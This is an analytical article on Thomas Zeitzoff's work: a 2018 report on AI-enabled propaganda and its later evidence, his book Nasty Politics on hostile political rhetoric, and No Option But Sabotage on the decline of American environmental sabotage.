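One technical defence is to detect forgeries and bots, which leads to a contest with the people who make them. Another is to authenticate genuine recordings, for example by certifying that a camera broadcast them live. Authentication doesn't depend on recognising each new kind of forgery, but it works only if honest people use it widely. A witness who films an air strike on an old phone may have no certificate, and viewers who have learned to demand one may dismiss real evidence.

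The report was more hopeful about the companies that run the platforms, with spam filtering as the model. Large email providers had made spam much less of a nuisance because they could see huge numbers of messages and improve one filter for everybody. Social media companies have similar advantages, and could also limit how fast accounts post or make users register under their offline identities.

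The comparison with spam is only partly convincing. Almost nobody wants spam, but many users enjoy and share political material that suits their side, whoever made it. The report also notes that the platforms' power is itself a danger. A company can use the same tools to hide criticism as it uses to hide propaganda. In 2014 Facebook disclosed that it had altered the news feeds of over half a million users to see whether this changed the emotional content of their own posts, which it did slightly.

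Registration under offline identities would also make surveillance easier, a drawback that the report's section on politics does not address. It would be harder for a foreign agency to run a thousand fake American accounts, but a government that could force or hack the company would get a list of its critics.

The last items on the list are better education, the teaching of critical thinking, and software that tells citizens which political campaigns are targeting them. The report expected only limited benefit from public awareness, since most people have heard of scam emails and some still fall for them. Overall, it predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. Yet none of its four main recommendations is specific to elections or propaganda. They are that policymakers and researchers work together, that AI researchers take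 misuse seriously, that the field borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of expert join the discussion.

### Zeitzoff's own remarks on AI

Zeitzoff gave his own views to American University when the report came out, shortly after US prosecutors had charged 13 Russians over propaganda in the 2016 election. He said that flooding an area with propaganda used to be difficult, and that the propaganda was obvious. With better AI, he said, governments could disrupt communication networks with "fake, paid trolls that look like real users". "Paid trolls" suggests human workers, so he may have meant a mixture of people and software, as in the bot packs of the time.

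He also worried about how much data companies such as Google and Facebook were collecting, and about what happens when people can no longer tell whether they are dealing with a human or a bot. "It's already here", he said. The big question for him, which he didn't claim to be able to answer, was whether it would become easier for dissidents to evade the government or for the government to track them.

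The report leans further towards governments than Zeitzoff did. It predicts that AI will help police detect crime, but notes that this would do nothing to prevent abuses by authoritarian states. Zeitzoff's more open question fits his earlier view that each side adapts to the other. Later in 2018, in his review of Patrikarakos's book, he played down the reach of false stories in the 2016 election. That is compatible with his concern about fake accounts, since propaganda can become cheaper to produce and harder to recognise and still reach few people who don't already agree with it.

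By mid-May 2025, Zeitzoff had written in a post on the social network Bluesky that AI in higher education was "coming whether we like it or not". He added that many students were using large language models, the software behind chatbots, but feared that any use was "cheating" and didn't know what the good uses were, such as help with coding.

### The forecasts and later evidence

The forecast about fake accounts has held up best. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* describes how Russia used AI to create more than 1,000 fake American profiles that spread pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian messages in the United States. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT, a Kremlin-linked news outlet, organised the bot farm's development and worked with agents of the FSB, Russia's security service. The effort began in earnest around the invasion of Ukraine. If that means early 2022, it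 falls within the report's five-year horizon.

This is very close to what Zeitzoff described in 2018, a government using accounts that look like those of ordinary users. But a thousand profiles is few for a country of more than 300 million people, and the number of accounts doesn't measure how many Americans read or believed the posts.

China is also a concern. In October 2025, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discussed the Chinese company GoLaxy and China's AI-driven influence operations on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. Influence operations are organised efforts to change opinion or behaviour by covert or deceptive means. Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on what they call "inauthentic, societal-scale manipulation by malicious actors", included three case studies of extensive campaigns, and concluded that AI's evolution poses new threats to social cohesion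 worldwide.

The word "inauthentic" matters because political campaigns also use AI openly. A candidate who runs an AI-made advertisement under his own name may mislead voters, but they know who is addressing them. A fake American profile run by a foreign government hides that government's involvement. The growth of AI-made campaign advertising is therefore poor evidence for the forecast about fake accounts. An advertisement that shows an opponent saying something he never said is relevant to the forecast about forged video.

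Washington Monthly's *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (2023) reported a study by Alex Stamos and Shelby Grossman of Stanford University. They found that AI could write misleading messages that were about as persuasive as real Russian and Iranian propaganda. Because software can produce such messages for far less money than people can, the finding supports the forecast that propaganda would become cheaper. It doesn't show that AI can find the right message for each person, which was the more alarming claim. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than those of 2026, so the result is better treated as a minimum for what AI can do now.

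Even a much more persuasive message has to reach people who are open to it. Zeitzoff told Barrett and colleagues that the dispute about social media and violence is over the size of the effect, and the same applies here. There is now strong evidence that governments run such operations. Showing that the operations change elections or conflicts would require comparing people who were exposed to them with similar people who were not, as Zeitzoff and Getmansky did with rocket range.

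A recent case of surveillance comes from a democracy, although the 2018 report expected the most serious problems in authoritarian states. For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centres. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful protest, so this activity is generally legal. An officer can find such posts with an ordinary keyword search. The case therefore shows that police want to monitor critics, which is half of the report's argument, but not that AI has made monitoring easier.

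Opposition to data centres also suggests a kind of conflict that the 2018 report left out. The report covers how people might use AI as a weapon, but leaves out AI's effects on jobs and on society at large. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that studies of AI and terrorism are incomplete for the same reason. It builds on Mauro Lubrano's work on anti-technology extremism and proposes that AI creates conditions that have historically preceded political violence, for example by reordering labour markets. On this account, AI could contribute to violence even if no terrorist ever used it, because people who blame it for their losses may attack the companies and officials they hold responsible. This theory about grievances is closer to Zeitzoff's experiments on anger in Israel than most of the 2018 report is.

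## Two books on hostile rhetoric and sabotage

Politicians insult and threaten each other even though voters tell pollsters they dislike it. Zeitzoff tries to explain why in his first book, *Nasty Politics* (2023). He had sketched part of the answer in a 2018 essay, *What Violent Rhetoric Does and Does Not Do*, where he argued that violent language matters less for persuading people than for showing a politician which allies will defend him and which will object. He also doubted that such language often causes violence, because politicians tend to use it where violence or polarisation already exists, and because people forget the times it failed, such as when Louisiana's voters rejected the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke for governor.

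### From insults to violence

"Nasty politics" is Zeitzoff's term for insults, accusations, intimidation, incitement and violence aimed at domestic political opponents. Kuttay (2024), in *Nasty Politics*, a review that shares the book's title, describes its "staircase model", which sorts this behaviour into six types by how threatening it is and how close to actual violence. Zeitzoff's essay and his summary of the book for The Conversation include examples from the bottom of the staircase to the top:

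| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Insult | Senator Cory Booker called Donald Trump a "physically weak specimen" in 2019 |
| Accusation | Trump said in 2023 that Joe Biden and a band of "thugs, misfits and Marxists" had tried to destroy American democracy |
| Intimidation | Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened in 2017 to "chop off the heads" of coup plotters |
| Incitement | Trump advocated roughing up protesters |
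| Violence | Greg Gianforte, a Montana Republican, body-slammed a reporter in 2017 |

The staircase ranks acts by how dangerous they are, but a politician who starts with insults won't necessarily move on to more dangerous ones. Insults are the most common acts and violence is the rarest. Gianforte won his 2018 election and later became governor.

### What politicians gain

Zeitzoff thinks that voters really do dislike nasty politics and punish it, but that politicians get other things from it. His view differs from two popular explanations, which are that nastiness works even though voters find it distasteful, and that voters secretly like it.

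One benefit of insults is attention. The media are more likely to cover an insult than a polite remark, and social media users are more likely to share it. In an invented example, 10 per cent of voters have heard of an outsider and half of those would vote for her, so her support is 5 per cent. She then makes a crude attack on the president and gets on television. After that, 60 per cent have heard of her, and only a fifth of them would vote for her, but her support has risen to 12 per cent. A party leader whom nearly everyone already knows would gain almost no recognition from the same attack, and would still lose the voters it put off.

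The other is a reputation for toughness, which voters want more when they feel threatened. According to Zeitzoff in American University's *The Dirty Secret About Nasty Politics*, such voters don't particularly like the politician and wish he would tone it down, but they want somebody who will fight for them. His example is Oleh Lyashko, a Ukrainian whom people had seen as a "carnival barker". When war began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, Lyashko formed a militia, recorded himself interrogating detainees and called his opponents "animal bastards". He came third in that year's presidential election, but people tired of the act and voted him out in 2019. This fits the theory, but the militia would have brought him news coverage anyway, so it is hard to tell whether voters responded to his toughness or to the publicity.

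Nastiness should therefore suit outsiders and opposition politicians best. Zeitzoff adds that incumbents who are losing power can also use it cynically to hold on. Trump is unusual because he started as an outsider and kept using nasty rhetoric after becoming his party's leader.

Before the 2022 invasion, Ukraine's politics was nastier than America's, even though its voters had weak party loyalties. In 2012 members of parliament punched and choked each other over the status of the Russian language. The Ukrainian case suggests that politics can be nasty without hatred between parties, though such hatred may well make American politics nastier.

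Zeitzoff also argues that nastiness affects who runs for office, probably because it changes what the job is like. The chief of the US Capitol Police testified in 2023 that threats against members of Congress had risen by more than 400 per cent in six years. Death threats give people who would be good at making laws a reason to stay out, but are less likely to deter those who enjoy a fight. Ordinary voters may drop out of politics too, which would leave more influence to those who are comfortable with violence.

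### The surveys and the newspaper series

For the book, Zeitzoff surveyed the public in the United States, Ukraine and Israel, polled local political elites, conducted in-depth interviews and analysed large social media datasets. He also compiled a list of over 400 reported incidents from Ukraine and almost 1,000 from the United States. In all three countries, people generally disliked nasty rhetoric, worried that it could lead to violence and gave less support to politicians who used it.

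The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who endorsed the book, called the public's distaste "ostensible", and some respondents may be giving the answer they think sounds respectable. Zeitzoff's evidence against this includes other research in which even ardent Trump supporters approved of Trump less when he was uncivil.

A bigger limitation is that surveys can't measure the attention politicians are supposed to gain. In a survey experiment, respondents have to read whatever the researcher gives them, so a dull politician gets as much notice as a rude one. Such an experiment can show that an insult reduces support among people who hear it, but not whether enough new people hear of the politician to make up for the loss.

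To measure change over time, Zeitzoff tracked the relative frequency of *New York Times* stories involving Congress that contained words such as "smear", "brawl" and "slander". The series has two large peaks, one in the 1850s before the Civil War and one in recent decades that culminated in the 2016 election. He concluded that nasty politics is more prevalent than at any time since the Civil War. The Charles Koch Foundation, which says it supports his work, went further in *What we're reading* (2023), stating that he "has the data to prove it".

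That claim is too strong, because the series measures how often journalists used certain words to write about nastiness. Relative frequency corrects for changes in how much the paper prints, and using a single newspaper gives some consistency over 170 years. But the counts can also change because words go in and out of fashion or editors judge news differently, and a story in which a senator complains of a "smear" counts whether or not anyone smeared him. The paper was founded in 1851, so the series also can't show whether the 1850s were worse than earlier decades.

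Press coverage of politicians can differ greatly from their behaviour. In *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to classify 2.2 million public statements by members of the January 2023 to January 2025 Congress. They counted a statement as a personal attack if it criticised someone's character, motives or integrity instead of their policies. On a test sample, the model's classifications matched those agreed by two human coders 97 per cent of the time. About 65 per cent of members made personal attacks in less than 1 per cent of their communications, yet the 25 most aggressive members got more cable news attention than the 75 least aggressive combined. If the press has become keener on conflict since the 1970s, the *Times* series would have risen even if Congress had behaved the same throughout.

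### Whether attacks pay

The same study supports Zeitzoff's argument about attention. A member who devoted 5 per cent of communications to personal attacks got about as much cable coverage as one who devoted 45 per cent to critical debate about policy. Posts with personal attacks averaged 606 retweets, compared with 244 for posts with critical debate.

Jacob and colleagues found no matching gain in donations, laws or votes. The result for donations is useful, but the one for votes is much weaker than it looks. It relies on margins in the 2022 election, and the members made their statements afterwards, so it can't show whether rudeness wins the next election. Members with safe majorities are ruder, but only because they sit in less competitive districts.

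*Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte 2025), a preliminary draft, has a better design for that question and reaches a different answer. Motte analysed 3 million tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2022. Toxic tweets got about 17 per cent more likes than other tweets by the same politician in the same week. He then identified days when a House member's tweets were in the most toxic 1 per cent by that member's own standards, and compared people in the district who took a large survey just before those days with people who took it just after. The share who intended to vote for the member rose by 2.4 percentage points in the following week, then fell back. The rise came mostly from voters who already leaned the member's way, while strong opponents moved further away. The effect appeared among voters who got their political news only from social media, but not among those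 who relied on television.

The two studies' findings can be reconciled. The most toxic 1 per cent of days is three or four days a year. If each adds 2.4 points for a week, the average gain over the year is only about 0.17 points, too small to detect by comparing election results across districts. A politician could still time insults for the last week of a campaign, and Jacob and colleagues found that attacks rose sharply before the 2024 election.

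The evidence on money is mixed as well. Mia Costa, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Grossmann (2025), in *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?*, that attacks on the other party are associated with more fundraising but don't win votes. *Blameocracy* (2025) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of a politician's tweets that blamed opponents for bad outcomes raised revenue from small donations by roughly 2.6 per cent in a county with average Twitter use, compared with about 0.5 per cent for tweets that claimed credit. But Jacob and colleagues would not class blame such as "her vote closed your hospital" as a personal attack, so donors may be responding to the accusation and not to the rudeness. Similarly, Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, found that House members who made more intensely political statements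 tended to gain vote share at the next election, but members can grandstand without insulting anybody.

Costa's findings are harder to reconcile with Zeitzoff's claim about outsiders. She found that legislators who attack the other party more than average tend to be senior and in the leadership. Jacob and colleagues found that members who made more personal attacks were no more or less likely to hold leadership posts, though in the House they had fewer seats on prestigious committees. Neither result rules out the theory, since members of Congress are hardly outsiders. The best test would include candidates who had never held office.

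One such candidate was Mehmet Oz, a television doctor who ran for the Senate as a Republican. PsyPost's *Mehmet Oz's provocative rhetoric served as a costly signal, new study suggests* describes three experiments in which more than 1,700 American conservatives saw posts by fictional Republican candidates, some using inflammatory pro-gun language and others conciliatory. The researchers think Oz used inflammatory language to show he was fit to be a Republican candidate. A costly signal is one that is hard to fake, and a remark that makes a candidate unacceptable to the other side may qualify. This is close to what Zeitzoff wrote about loyalty in 2018, and it would explain why newcomers need harsh words more than colleagues the party already trusts.

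### Why environmental sabotage declined

Zeitzoff's second book, *No Option But Sabotage* (Oxford University Press, 16 February 2026), examines why radical American environmentalists largely gave up sabotage just as climate change was becoming more urgent. The book grew out of a student's question about why worry about climate change hadn't produced more environmental terrorism like that of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber".

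According to American University's *No Compromise in Defense of Mother Earth*, Zeitzoff conducted more than 150 interviews with current and former activists, other leftists, experts and law enforcement. He also ran three surveys and built a database of more than 1,300 incidents between 1995 and 2022, from tree sits to arson.

The movement took some of its early tactics from Edward Abbey's *The Monkey Wrench Gang* (1975), a novel about misfits who sabotage bulldozers and trains in the American Southwest. The novel helped inspire Earth First!, a group that emerged in the early 1980s and used sabotage to protect wilderness. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a more destructive network, appeared in the 1990s. It had no leaders, and anyone who set out to cause economic damage and took care not to harm life could act in its name. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI ranked ecoterrorism,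 which it defined to include violence against property, as the top domestic terror threat. Zeitzoff was surprised that a movement that "never killed anyone" had ranked first.

Prospect's *The great schism in eco-activism* (2026) recounts that arson and sabotage fell sharply after 2003, while courts jailed dozens of activists, some for decades. Zeitzoff attributes the decline partly to these sentences and partly to the loss of trust between friends. Activists, especially in the Pacific Northwest, had learned sabotage through punk shows, bookshops, forest camps and the animal rights movement, where they also met people they could trust with a secret. Informants and grand juries destroyed that trust, so the police did more damage to the movement than the number of arrests suggests.

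The first big round of arrests in Operation Backfire, the FBI's main investigation of the ELF, came in December 2005. Those arrests can't have started a decline that began two years earlier, although they may explain why sabotage didn't recover. Earlier prosecutions or the general mood after 2001 could have started the decline.

Some older activists have another explanation. One, whom Zeitzoff calls Nathan, says "the kids are busy elsewhere", with causes such as racial justice, abortion rights and Gaza. This reflects an old split between people who put wilderness first and those who see environmental damage as part of a wider social injustice. If Nathan is right, less repression wouldn't bring sabotage back, because the likely recruits have other priorities. The two explanations are hard to separate, since young people may have chosen other causes partly because they saw what happened to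 the ELF.

The database has a similar weakness to the *Times* series. It includes only actions that left a public record, and journalists are more likely to report a fire than a disabled bulldozer. Zeitzoff accepts that it probably undercounts actions. His survey of activists was small and drew on a narrow group, so it is weak evidence about the movement as a whole. The surveys of the public are more informative, and found much more support for civil disobedience than for arson.

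Reviewers have disagreed about what the book recommends. In *To save the planet, take to the streets*, a review for the British socialist newspaper *Morning Star*, Hikins first calls the title an open question and then concludes that "we have no option but sabotage". David Pellow, a scholar of radical environmentalism, took the message to be that we need every "peaceful and nonviolent" tool. Zeitzoff told American University that the title is "rhetorical", and many of his interviewees wanted research on the best nonviolent tactics. The left-wing magazine CounterPunch interviewed him about how far activists are willing to go in *No Option But Sabotage w/ Thomas Zeitzoff* (2026).

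The book ends with four possible futures and no prediction: the status quo, demobilisation, escalation, and a "pro-democracy fusion" in which environmentalists join a broad movement against the Trump administration. Prospect's reviewer thought Zeitzoff clearly favoured the last. When a gunman killed the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024, several activists sent Zeitzoff excited messages, and one called the shooting "great". Such private enthusiasm is a poor guide to what people will do, particularly when they are recalling their youth, and eighteen months later environmentalists still weren't driving the rise in political violence.

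### Hacking and surveillance

Since physical sabotage is so risky, one might expect activists to turn to hacking. Zeitzoff became interested in this in 2021, when criminals used ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, against the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline. The attack hit servers and payroll systems, not the pipeline itself, but still led to long queues at petrol stations.

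Zeitzoff and Gold (2024), in *Cyber and contentious politics*, asked a nationally diverse sample of Americans about the tactics of radical environmentalists. Respondents supported cyber tactics more than property destruction and physical sabotage. They still found cyber sabotage more acceptable when the survey experiment described it as equally destructive, which suggests that they weren't just assuming hacking does less damage.

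Activists could therefore lose less public sympathy by hacking, but few have tried it. Zeitzoff gives several reasons in American University's *What Happened to the Radical Environmental Movement?* Hacking takes rare skills, and people tend to join the movement out of love for nature rather than computers. Many distrust technology altogether. Zeitzoff and Gold found that Americans with stronger anti-technology views supported direct action more, so the movement's natural sympathisers may be among those least likely to know how to hack. Hackers also leave digital footprints that make them easier for the police to catch, and they face long sentences.

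The interviews gave more evidence that activists were exposed to surveillance than that they gained from technology. Zeitzoff called these activists among the most cautious people he had interviewed. They asked him for identification, refused Google Calendar invitations, used PO boxes and preferred encrypted messages. Encryption helped them, but they used it mainly to protect themselves. Law-abiding environmental groups benefit more from technology because they can raise money and monitor companies online without hiding who they are.

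In 2018 Zeitzoff left open whether technology would do more to help dissidents hide or governments find them. He now thinks that better security and longer prison sentences have shifted the advantage towards the government and away from would-be saboteurs in the United States. However, his sample includes many people who lived through Operation Backfire, and they have more reason than most to think they are being watched.

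The two books explain choices that carry very different risks. A politician who insults a rival does it in public, gets attention the same day and rarely risks prison. So *Nasty Politics* is about incentives, which Zeitzoff could study through tweets, news stories and polls. A saboteur needs accomplices who will keep quiet for years, so in *No Option But Sabotage* Zeitzoff pays more attention to where activists met, whom they trusted and what happened to their friends. Much of that information exists only in people's memories, and those who broke the law have good reasons not to tell him everything.
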